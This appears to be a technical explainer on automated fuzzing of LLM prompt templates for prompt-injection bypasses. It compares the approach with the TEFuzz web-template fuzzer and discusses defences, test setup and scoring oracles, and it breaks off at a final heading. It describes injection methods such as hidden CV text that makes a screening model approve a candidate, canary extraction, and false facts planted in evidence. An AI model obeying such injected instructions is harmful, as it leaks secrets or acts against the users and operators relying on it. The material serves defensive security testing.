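# Automated fuzzing for prompt-injection bypasses in LLM application prompt templates

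## Prompt templates, injection and fuzzing

A large language model (LLM) continues the text it is given. Most software built on an LLM creates that text by copying outside data into a slot in a fixed piece of text, called the prompt template. A help desk, for example, might use a template that contains instructions for summarising tickets, a few rules, and a slot for the ticket itself. In a prompt injection attack on this help desk, someone writes a ticket that contains instructions, and the model carries them out as if the help desk had written them.

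Developers add protections in and around the template to stop this. A bypass is an input that makes the application do what those protections are meant to prevent. Fuzzing is a way to look for bypasses automatically. It is a software-testing technique in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and checks whether each one causes misbehaviour.

### From template to token stream

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, describes the usual structure of a prompt template. A system instruction holds the standing rules and sometimes confidential information, a task statement tells the model what to do this time, and a templating engine inserts the data into a slot at run time. Handlebars, one such engine, comes from web development, where it is used to build pages. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for LLM applications, accepts Handlebars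 as a prompt format.

Chat models add a second layer. They expect a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool (the result of a program the model called). The documentation page Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains what happens to that list: software converts it into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with special control tokens to show where each message starts and whose it is. These control tokens are the role markers. They differ from model to model, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. (A "chat template" in Hugging Face's sense is the model's own message format. The application's prompt template sits one layer above it.)

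OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models describes one such template, the harmony format. Each message starts with a marker and the name of the role, followed by a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The format combines rules, instructions, the user's question and tool results into a single string, which is the model's only input. The string ends with the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

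An application can discard even this much structure by rendering the whole template to one string and sending it as a single user message. Rashidi's experiments follow this common pattern, which gives the developer's rules and the outside data the same priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *The Instruction Hierarchy* against pasting a document straight after a request to summarise it. They advised developers to put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message.

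### Direct and indirect injection

Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the application's end user supplies it. For example, a customer of a translation service might try to use the model for something else for free. An indirect injection arrives in third-party content, such as a web page or a tool result, and the user may be its victim. They treat jailbreaks separately. Unlike an injection, which targets the application, a jailbreak targets the safety behaviour that a developer trained into the model, and it need not contradict any instruction in the prompt.

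Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, points out that even a plain text file can carry an indirect injection, and that an attacker can hide the words from human readers with white text on a white background or with non-printing characters. Emails, shared documents and tool results can carry one too. In a simple case, a candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model in a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate, and the model does so.

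According to Microsoft, text that influences a model's output is a vulnerability only when data leaks or the application takes an action its user did not intend, since all text in a prompt is meant to influence the output. The definition of a bypass therefore refers to the application's protections. Without a statement of what those protections should prevent, a tester can't tell which odd outputs are bypasses.

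### The protections

Delimiters mark where the slot text begins and ends, and the template includes an instruction to obey nothing between them. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, has three modes. The first surrounds the text with a randomised delimiter, so an attacker cannot easily guess it and close the slot early. The second, datamarking, inserts a special character throughout the text so that every part of it is marked. The third encodes the text, for instance in base64, which the model can decode but is unlikely to mistake for the developer's prose.

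Character escaping rewrites characters with structural meaning so that slot text cannot reproduce the template's markers. Its effect depends on whether a parser or the model processes the text next. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes how Semantic Kernel encodes inserted values by default, parses the prompt into messages, and then decodes the content. A ticket that contains message tags therefore cannot create an extra system message. But the model still receives the original characters inside the user message, and an instruction in ordinary English passes through unchanged. The automatic encoding also skipped custom types, anonymous types and collections until Microsoft (2025) changed the framework to raise an error when a developer passes such a value with encoding switched on. Rashidi found that HTML escaping covers only some kinds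 of role marker.

Instructions around the slot work through their wording and position. Developers can put a warning before the slot so that the model treats what follows as data, and repeat their own instruction after the slot so that it comes last in the prompt. In *PROMPTFUZZ*, Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested against templates that had both, calling the warning pre-defence and the repetition post-defence.

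Filters operate outside the prompt. An input filter examines the slot text before it reaches the model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for instance, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. An output filter examines the response and blocks dangerous parts of it, such as an image link that would send private data to an outside server when the user's browser loads it. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower an attack's chance of success, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular harm whatever the model does. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic, while blocking a known route for leaking data is deterministic.

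Lastly, developers of models train them to rank instructions by source, a policy known as the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now of historical interest only. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow. Then

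Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

In words, the model honours a lower-ranking instruction only where it can do so without breaking a higher one.

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out the intended behaviour of its models, is stricter about outside data. It gives no authority to tool messages or to quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. Any tester will meet cases where the two rules conflict, such as a ticket in a tool message that asks for one harmless extra word at the end of the summary. A response can contain both the summary and the word, so under the rule in *IH-Challenge* the model should add the word unless a higher instruction forbids additions. Under the Model Spec it should ignore the request unless a higher instruction has delegated authority to the ticket. If the template explicitly forbids additions, the model should leave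 the word out under both rules.

Under the Model Spec, unquoted plain text in a user message counts as a candidate instruction with the user's authority. A ticket inserted unquoted into a template slot in that message therefore has the same authority as the user's own request, unless it is marked as untrusted. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues more generally that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training gives more influence to text with a privileged label. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

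### Why a slot is not a query parameter

Prompt injection often reminds programmers of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, the application pastes the field's contents into a query, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command, whatever characters it contains. Because a template slot looks much like a parameter, programmers may expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

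*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, warns that comparing the two is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the separation. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, and no parser separates the template from the text inserted into its slot. Delimiters, warnings and training are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. The author, David C, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that an outsider can always, in principle, manipulate into misusing its privileges.

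Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied model internals and found that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its role marker. The marker therefore does not work as the boundary developers assume it to be.

The best evidence on the other side is that training helps a good deal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, and its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training pairs by running two conflicting text-processing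 instructions as Python programs. Still, a model at 88.2% fails more than one time in ten against a determined person, which a parameterised query does not. These results count against the view that nothing can be done, but they don't contradict David C's claim, which is about guarantees.

A reviewer can read a web application's source code, see that every query uses parameters, and stop worrying about those queries. Reading a prompt template can reveal a missing delimiter or an unescaped slot, but the tester has to run inputs to find out how often the remaining protections hold.

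### The fuzzing loop

Experts can do this by hand, often well, but Yu and colleagues note that manual testing is slow and that testers must repeat it whenever the model changes. Their PromptFuzz adapts a loop that software fuzzers have used for decades. For a prompt template, the loop runs as follows.

1. Seed: collect some starting inputs, written by people or taken from existing collections.
2. Select: pick one seed from the pool, at random or by its past success.
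3. Mutate: turn it into a new input. A mutator for ordinary software may flip single bits, but that would only produce gibberish here, so PromptFuzz has a language model rephrase, shorten, expand or combine texts while keeping their sense.
4. Run: put the new input in the slot and send it to the target, meaning the whole application with its template, model, filters and tools.
5. Judge: let an oracle, a fixed check on what happened, decide whether the input was a bypass.
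6. Keep: add promising inputs to the pool as new seeds, and return to the second step until the budget runs out.

In 2024, the best inputs from PromptFuzz reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts in a public injection competition within two hours. The models used then are long out of date, so the ranking doesn't indicate how often a current application would fail, but it does show that PromptFuzz could compete with experienced people. A similar loop is now also used for defence. When Guo and colleagues trained a model, an attacker model proposed a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of the model being trained, and revised it within a fixed number of calls.

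How well the search works depends partly on what the tester can see. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights and can use gradients to choose changes to the input. Gradients show how a small change would shift the probability of a chosen output. PromptFuzz is a black-box method that sends text and reads the answer. Many conventional fuzzers fall between the two, recording which parts of the program's code each input reaches. TEFuzz, which tests the template engines of web software, also has a real parser to test. A hosted LLM provides neither coverage data nor a parser. People testing their own application still see more than an outsider would, because they have access to the template, the rendered prompt and the filter's decisions, even without the model's weights.

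### A support-ticket summariser in five variants

A small application that summarizes each customer ticket for a member of staff can illustrate these ideas through a whole test. Its template has a system instruction, a task and a slot for the ticket, separated by role markers in angle brackets. The system instruction describes the job and contains a canary, which is a unique secret string, and an order never to reveal it. The task is to write a two-sentence summary and nothing else. The application renders the template to a single string and sends it as one user message. The attacker is a customer who controls only the ticket, so this is indirect injection.

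A test input can have one of two harmless goals. The first is to make the canary appear in the summary, which would prove a leak. The second is to make the model output a marker, a unique meaningless string (unrelated to the role markers above), which would prove that the model followed an instruction from the slot. Rashidi used the same two goals in 16 scenarios, including customer support. A summariser is a convenient target because, as Wallace and colleagues argue, no instruction in the data is legitimate in a closed task like this, so the model should summarise the text whatever it contains.

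| Variant | Change from V1 | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | None; no protection around the slot | Baseline |
| V2 | Delimiters around the ticket, with an order to obey nothing inside them | The model can tell where the data begins and ends |
| V3 | HTML escaping of the ticket | The ticket cannot reproduce the template's role markers |
| V4 | The task instruction again, after the ticket | The developer's instruction comes last |
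| V5 | A filter that examines the ticket before insertion | Suspicious tickets never reach the model |

Each of V2 to V5 differs from V1 in only one respect. A working product would combine several protections, but testing them together would make it hard to tell which one stopped an input. If an input succeeds against V1 in most runs but hardly ever against V3, the escaping in V3 is probably stopping it. V1's template has no protections, so when an input fails there too, the model's own training was the only defense.

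## How template-escape fuzzing works in web software

Web developers used templates long before language models existed, and security researchers have built fuzzers for the template engines that fill them in. In *Remote Code Execution from SSTI in the Sandbox*, Zhao, Zhang and Yang (2023) ran a fuzzer called TEFuzz against seven template engines written in PHP. TEFuzz collects seeds, probes them, repairs the test cases that fail and groups the results. Someone testing prompt templates can reuse parts of this procedure, and the parts that don't transfer show why a model is harder to fuzz than a parser.

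### Template escape

A web template is a small program that mixes the HTML of a page with tags that print a variable, call a function or define a reusable block. Most popular engines translate the template into a PHP file, store that file and run it whenever someone requests the page, which is faster than interpreting the tags each time.

An attacker who can write template code can make the server run it. This is server-side template injection, the SSTI in the paper's title. Many engines limit the damage with a sandbox, a mode that forbids the tags and functions that could run arbitrary PHP. TEFuzz searches for ways around the sandbox. Some of the template's text, such as the name of a block, ends up in the PHP file the engine generates. If the engine doesn't check the name properly, certain characters in it can close the surrounding PHP construct, and PHP then treats the rest of the name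 as code. Zhao and colleagues call this template escape. They found only two earlier examples in the US National Vulnerability Database, both in the Smarty engine.

The attacker here already controls the template, which does happen in practice. Of 80 known SSTI vulnerabilities that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, 25 came from normal features such as letting users customise a site's appearance. This attacker still has more control than the customer in the help-desk example, who controls only a slot.

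### Seeds and probes

Zhao and colleagues took their seeds from each engine's documentation and from the test files in its source code. This gave them 2,527 fragments of template code, of which 1,621 ran without error. Repairing failed fragments, as described below, added another 107, for a total of 1,728 seeds. The collection took about three and a half hours of human work. Official examples make good seeds because they follow the engine's grammar, so TEFuzz doesn't have to learn it.

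Only some parts of a seed reach the generated PHP. To find them, TEFuzz runs a separate test case for each position in the seed, with a unique string inserted there, and searches the generated file for the string. If the string appears, the position is a possible escape point. Otherwise, TEFuzz discards the test case.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the seed defines a Smarty block named "title". When TEFuzz puts the unique string in front of that name, the string appears in the generated PHP inside a function call, a comment and an array. Each has its own syntax, so characters that would break out of the comment may have no effect in the array.

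The 1,728 seeds produced 64,491 probes, about 37 per seed, and 36,540 of them had an escape point. Many of these were near duplicates. For example, inserting a string before the first letter of a block's name and inserting one before its last letter produce two probes for the same escape point. TEFuzz therefore counts two probes as different only if they ran different lines of the engine's code or if the string landed on different lines of the generated file. This cut the 36,540 probes to 4,484.

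### Syntax characters

An attacker's text reaches the PHP file at an escape point, but it can change the code's structure only if it contains something with a special meaning in PHP, such as a semicolon or a closing bracket. Zhao and colleagues compiled a list of 134 special characters and escape sequences, taking the characters from the PHP specification and adding a few common escape sequences, including the one that ends a comment. TEFuzz tries them at the escape points of each interesting case and moves on to the next case after the first success.

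TEFuzz's oracle reports an escape if the generated file causes a PHP error or if the structure of its code has changed. A PHP parser can check both conditions, so nobody has to interpret the output. In the Smarty example, the comment-ending sequence closes the comment early and leaves the rest of the block's name outside it. TEFuzz created 546,893 mutated cases, and 661 of them triggered an escape.

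### Repairing failed test cases

Inserting text at arbitrary positions often breaks the template itself. The engine then stops with an error before generating any PHP, and the tester learns nothing about the escape point. TEFuzz matches the error message against a list of repair rules. It creates missing files, closes unclosed tags, and changes illegal attribute values until the engine accepts them. A repaired case may fail again for another reason, so TEFuzz allows two rounds of repair.

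Zhao and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, which was feasible because each engine has few distinct error messages. They wrote an average of 5.4 rules per engine, from one for ThinkPHP to 13 for Smarty.

Repair succeeded more often as the run went on. It fixed 12% of the 906 failing seeds, 49% of the 8,025 failing probes and 73% of the 54,645 failing mutated cases. No rule could fix some of the seeds, because they needed third-party plug-ins or used tags that the sandbox forbids. Most errors in the mutated cases had a few similar causes. In total, 44,103 of 63,576 errors were repaired, or 69.4%. The paper's text gives 64,491 errors, but this is probably a mistake, since that is the number of probes and doesn't fit the 69.4% stated beside it, and the slides also give 63,576.

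TEFuzz found 111 bugs without repair and 135 with it. Repair mattered most for the engines with few bugs. Without it, TEFuzz missed Mustache's only bug and two of Smarty's three.

### From triggering cases to bugs

Several of the 661 triggering cases could share one cause, so TEFuzz clusters again, this time by similarity. Let A and B be the sets of engine code lines that two cases ran. Their coverage similarity is the Jaccard index,

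J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of lines they share divided by the number that either of them ran. Suppose each case ran 1,000 lines. If they share 980, the index is 980/1,020, or about 0.96. If they share 970, it is 970/1,030, or about 0.94. TEFuzz also compares the lines of PHP in which the inserted text landed, using edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one line into the other. It treats two cases as the same bug only if both similarities exceed 0.95.

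The threshold is deliberately high because if TEFuzz merges two different bugs, one of them disappears from the results, whereas a duplicate only takes extra time to check. The clustering left 170 groups, and a manual check of 200 triggering cases found no different bugs merged together. Zhao and colleagues then traced the 170 groups to the responsible lines of engine code, counting cases with the same faulty lines as one bug. This took about 79 hours and left 135 confirmed bugs.

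In the last stage, TEFuzz tries to turn each bug into an exploit. An escape usually breaks the PHP file, so TEFuzz identifies the construct around the escape point and adds text on either side to make the file valid again. It produced a candidate exploit for each of the 135 bugs, but the template engines rejected 80 candidates because the added text fit PHP's grammar but violated the template's. The other 55 worked, including at least one for each of the six engines that had bugs.

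The paper lists intermediate counts for each engine, but three of its totals differ from the sum of their rows. The slides give yet another set of counts.

| Count | Total in the paper | Sum of the paper's rows | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,728 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| Probes | 64,491 | 64,491 | 63,975 |
| Interesting cases | 36,540 | 40,978 | not given |
| Interesting cases after clustering | 4,484 | 3,868 | 5,070 |
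| Mutated cases | 546,893 | 461,501 | 630,518 |
| Triggering cases | 661 | 661 | not given |
| Clusters | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Confirmed bugs | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Working exploits | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The row for Twig, the one engine without a bug, fits the method exactly. None of its 850 interesting cases led to an escape, so TEFuzz should have tried all 134 characters on each, and 850 × 134 is the 113,900 in the table. That is some reason to trust the rows over the totals. The disagreement between rows and totals doesn't affect the number of bugs, but it means the intermediate counts can't be treated as precise.

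The whole search takes little computing and human time by the standards of LLM testing. In an appendix on reproducing the work, Zhao and colleagues budget 50 hours of computing and 30 minutes of human time for the detection experiment. To add an engine, a tester needs seeds and a driver, which is a short program that passes templates to the engine. Repair rules are optional.

The bugs also suggested specific fixes. In 120 cases the engine had accepted characters that its template grammar should have excluded, and in 15 it had failed to neutralise characters with special meaning in PHP. Latte, which had 49 bugs, allowed symbols such as semicolons in variable names and copied those names into the generated PHP. Only Twig chose its escaping based on where the text would be inserted.

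### The same steps for a prompt template

Most of TEFuzz's steps have a counterpart in the test of a prompt template, here the support-ticket summariser.

| Step | Web template in TEFuzz | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's input | Template code | Text for a slot, such as a ticket |
| Seeds | Examples from documentation and engine tests | Ordinary tickets and known kinds of injection |
| Probing | Unique string at every position, then a search of the generated PHP | Unique string in the ticket, then a search of the rendered prompt |
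| Mutation | 134 PHP characters and sequences at the escape points | Role markers and delimiters, but also instructions in ordinary language |
| Oracle | PHP error or changed code structure | Canary or marker in the summary |
| Repair | Rules matched to the engine's error messages | Changes prompted by a format error, a filter's decision or a refusal |
| Clustering | Lines of code run, and where the text landed | Behaviour profile across template variants and repeated runs |
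| Final product | Exploit that runs a harmless command | Bypass that repeatedly produces a harmless marker |

Probing is the part of TEFuzz that transfers best to prompt templates. Ordinary software renders the prompt, so the tester can search the rendered text for a unique string, much as TEFuzz searches the PHP file. Finding the string is less informative here, because slots exist to carry text into the prompt and text from nearly every position in a ticket will reach it, whereas only a little over half of TEFuzz's probes reached the PHP file. The tester learns more from which characters survive unchanged. After rendering, the model processes the prompt instead of ordinary software, and four of TEFuzz's assumptions fail.

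### Where the comparison fails

TEFuzz can run each test case once because the same template produces the same PHP file every time. A model usually samples its answer, so the same ticket may produce the marker in one run and an ordinary summary in the next. If a ticket works in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). Running each of TEFuzz's 546,893 mutated cases ten times would take almost 5.5 million model calls, or about two months at one call per second, so a prompt fuzzer has to work with far fewer inputs and choose them more carefully.

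PHP also has a grammar, so Zhao and colleagues had a finite list of characters to try and a parser to check the result. Prompts have neither, because the boundary between instruction and data in a prompt is, as Rashidi puts it, "purely textual". Role markers are the closest equivalent to syntax characters, and they are worth testing. But an attacker can write an instruction in ordinary English without them, so no list of characters can be complete, and no fix like Twig's can cover every case.

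Mutated text also has to make sense to the model, so PromptFuzz rephrases its seeds instead of flipping bits. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *VeriGrey* that the text should suit the user's task. They test LLM agents, which are applications that let a model choose and call tools. A model will often ignore an injected request unrelated to what the user asked for, so their mutators connect the injected task to the user's.

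TEFuzz uses code coverage in both rounds of clustering, but coverage measures almost nothing about a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which can run the same lines of its own code whether the model asks to read a file or to overwrite one. Their fuzzer, VeriGrey, instead records the sequence of tools that the agent calls and keeps inputs that produce a new sequence. With GPT-4.1 as the model, VeriGrey outperformed a black-box baseline by 33% at finding indirect injection vulnerabilities on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and did clearly worse with this feedback switched off. This substitute for coverage can help only in an application that has tools. The ticket summariser has none, so its sequence would be empty for every ticket.

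Finally, a model seldom reports an error. Smarty's error message often identifies the unclosed tag when a mutated template fails. A failed ticket instead produces a normal two-sentence summary, so the tester can't tell whether the ticket came close to succeeding. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) raises the same problem in safety testing, where responses do little to distinguish prompts that had the same outcome. It uses signals from inside the model instead, which the tester must be able to access. An application that takes actions provides more feedback. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a fuzzer for AI browsers that records console errors, page changes and network requests, and passes them to the model that writes the next input. Error messages from the software around a model can still guide repairs, but most failed tickets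 produce none, so a fuzzer can't rely on them alone.

### Tools that carry over part of the procedure

A few literature searches turned up no published tool that applies the whole TEFuzz procedure to prompts, but the searches were too few to rule one out. Several tools apply parts of the procedure.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest tool by name. It tests safety training by mutating the model's own chat template, the message format one layer below the application's prompt template. It doesn't use slot probing, error-driven repair or clustering. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues) uses black-box search to find indirect injections. It starts with a collection of good seeds and selects among them with Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried.

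Yuan Zhang and Min Yang, who co-wrote the TEFuzz paper, later worked on LLM agents. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, which they wrote with Liu, Zhang and colleagues, presents AgentFuzz, a tool that looks for prompts that lead an agent to pass dangerous input to a sensitive function, such as one that executes code. Because the bug is in the agent's ordinary code, some conventional feedback is useful again, including how far a test case got along the path to that function. AgentFuzz also compares the prompt with the argument that the function's component received. Text that appears in both shows which part of the prompt to mutate, which is similar to the information TEFuzz gets from its unique string. In 20 open-source agent applications, AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

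In some applications, web template injection and prompt injection are parts of the same attack. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) discusses a case from Liu and colleagues in which an application ran the model's reply as a template in Jinja2, a Python template engine. An attacker who could influence the reply through a prompt injection therefore controlled template code, and TEFuzz assumes this control from the start. The application would have been just as unsafe if it had run any other untrusted text as a template, so the model didn't create the vulnerability. The ticket summariser would have the same flaw if it rendered each summary as a template. A tester should check for that separately, because template code from the ticket could run on the server even if neither the canary nor the marker appeared in the summary.

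## Setting up the test and defining a bypass

A mistake in the setup affects every test case in a campaign and may leave no trace. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt-injection benchmark for LLM agents and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the model. The software inserted a text only if a field matched one of four fixed strings. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the attack, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack trial. One open model's attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 0% after Shaw corrected the delivery and the scoring.

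### Permission and isolation

Testers need permission from the application's owner and from the owners of any outside service that the test traffic will reach, including the model provider unless the model runs on the tester's own hardware. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out proprietary models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Requests for a meaningless marker should cause less alarm than requests for harmful content, but a campaign still sends thousands of inputs that look like attacks. Using a separate account is safer, because a suspension then won't take the real help desk offline.

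The campaign should run on an isolated copy of the application that holds invented tickets and no customer data. The tester replaces each tool with a stub that records the call and returns a prepared answer without sending an email or changing a real record. Some tools need a fuller substitute. Shaw runs database commands in a real SQL engine held in memory, so a destructive command has effects that the tester can observe. Each scenario also gets its own mailbox, files and tables, so that one test can't change the conditions of the next. The ticket summariser has no tools, but if it caches summaries, the tester must switch the cache off. Otherwise, repeated runs of a ticket will all return the first answer.

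### What to fix before the first query

The tester decides which slot the attacker controls and what the attacker knows. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Zhang, Bertran and colleagues restrict each attacker to the text and information available to that attacker's role. For example, a buyer in a refund dispute can write only the buyer's evidence. The summariser's customer can't see the template, the canary or a randomised delimiter. The tester can see all three and should use them to explain results, but not to write inputs, because an input that copies the delimiter from a log would demonstrate a bypass that no customer could produce.

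The model's version and settings are part of the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt, the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. A provider may move a general model name to a new version during a campaign, so the tester should request a dated snapshot where one exists. The other settings should match production. Even setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical. When Rashidi ran the same tests three times at that setting, the success rate in one condition varied by 6 percentage points.

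The query budget has to cover confirming findings as well as searching for them. Running one finding 20 times against each of the summariser's five variants takes 100 calls, so confirming 50 findings takes 5,000. This can be cheap with small models; Rashidi's 5,760 trials, for example, cost $1.63 in total.

For each test case, the log should contain the rendered prompt, the filters' decisions, every tool call with its arguments, and the output before and after filtering. Shaw also logs the code version, a hash of the test suite, and any calls a defence blocked. Recording blocked calls lets testers distinguish attacks the defence stopped from those the model never attempted. If the oracle later turns out to be wrong, testers can correct it and use these logs to rescore old runs without new queries.

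Shaw's software also won't start if there is no place to insert an attack text, if the benign task would never involve reading that text, or if the success condition refers to a tool that doesn't exist.

### Four kinds of oracle

For the summariser, a bypass occurs when the canary reaches the staff member, or when the model adds the marker to the summary as the ticket instructs. If a filter removes the canary from the output, the model has leaked it but the application hasn't, and the tester should record that as a separate outcome.

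The four common kinds of oracle make different mistakes.

| Oracle | Bypasses it misses | What it falsely reports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on a canary or marker | Partial or reworded leaks; false facts in the summary | A summary that quotes the marker from the ticket |
| Observed side effect | Harmful calls with small errors; harm done only in text | A legitimate call to the same tool |
| No refusal phrase in the output | Outputs that apologise and then obey | Refusals in unexpected words; ordinary summaries |
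| A model acting as judge | Success behind an opening refusal; subtle changes | Partial success; text that only resembles success |

An **exact match** on a long random string almost never happens by chance. Rashidi's benign runs, 384 by the paper's design, produced no canary and no marker. But those runs had no marker in the slot, so they couldn't reveal the summariser's most likely false positive, in which an honest summary repeats the marker while reporting that the customer asked for it to be printed. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tells its judge not to count an attack as successful merely because the injected instruction appears in the record. A string match can't distinguish quoting an instruction from obeying it. One remedy is to put the marker in the ticket in two separate parts and ask the model to join them, so that quoting the ticket doesn't reproduce the complete string.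 However, a weak model may join the parts incorrectly even when it obeys.

Exact match also misses attacks that contain no instruction. In an example from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, a buyer's evidence claims that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, although the order record gives $899.99. An agent that acts on the claim refunds too much, and no marker appears. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks that openly stated the attacker's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A campaign that uses only markers could therefore overrate such a defence. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues check amounts and recipients with code. Where the harm is in free text, code extracts the relevant field and a model answers one yes-or-no question about it. These scores agreed with human annotators in 97.2% of judgments.

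**Side effects.** A tool call is good evidence of a bypass if the oracle checks its arguments. Shaw scored 258 attack runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's intended tool counted, and 1.2% when the call also had to contain the attacker's arguments. Most of the difference came from agents that had ignored the injection and used the same tool for the user's task. The error is smaller when the user's task doesn't need the attacker's tool. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), the agent called only the attacker's tool in at least 97.5% of successes, and also requiring a complete set of arguments didn't change the direction of any result.

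An oracle can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises the benchmark AgentDojo for counting an attack as successful only if it produces exactly the change the attacker wanted. If an agent forwards private emails but mistypes the address, or forwards only some of them, AgentDojo records a failed attack. Logging such attempts as a separate outcome preserves a record of them without inflating the success rate.

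**Refusal phrases.** Jailbreak studies often search a response for phrases like "I'm sorry" and count the attack as successful if they find none. This doesn't work for the summariser. A model that ignores an injection writes an ordinary summary with no refusal, so the oracle would report a bypass for nearly every failed injection.

Phrase matching is inconsistent even at finding refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses, while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), it found only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 responses. The responses it flags are usually real refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), 63 of 67 were, and the other four were substantive answers with the matched phrase in the middle.

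### How accurate is a model acting as judge?

A judge can detect outcomes that string matching would miss, such as a summary slanted in the customer's favour. Its accuracy depends heavily on the question it is given and the outputs it assesses.

In *PISmith* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, decided whether a response had carried out the injected task. Two human annotators agreed with it on 196 of 200 cases, the best result for injection. In the other four, the model had accepted a partial or ambiguous result as a success.

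Judges of harmful content do much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges, all built on models from 2024 or earlier, on 596 human-labeled responses. A classifier trained for the purpose found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The other three judges, which were small general-purpose models, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response reversed between 39% and 88% of these three models' correct "harmful" verdicts. A judge with this weakness could miss a bypass in a summary that opens with an apology and then reveals the canary.

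Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the labels, or about 22%, were "harmful" (the paper swaps the two percentages). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. The sample leaves out obvious refusals, so the result doesn't apply to outputs in general, and it can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But the sample resembles a fuzzer's collection, since a fuzzer also keeps what its oracle flags. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

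The narrower question probably explains much of the better result in *PISmith*. It is easier to decide whether a response carried out one specified task than whether the response is harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the oracle reports, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly reports as successes. The expected measured rate is

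E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When real bypasses are rare, the second term dominates. Gao's figures imply 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses, which gives the trained classifier an FPR of about 16%. Suppose an oracle with the same error rates scored 10,000 test cases, 100 of them real bypasses. It would report 97 of the real ones and about 1,580 false ones, so only about 6% of its reports would be correct. Gao suggests multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. That precision has to be measured on the campaign's own reports, because the 83.5% from Gao's much more balanced sample would be far too high in a case like this.

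Someone therefore has to read a sample of the outputs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible procedure, in which an annotator read 100 responses without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The sample favoured the types of response that a judge was most likely to get wrong.

### When 312 candidates became 19

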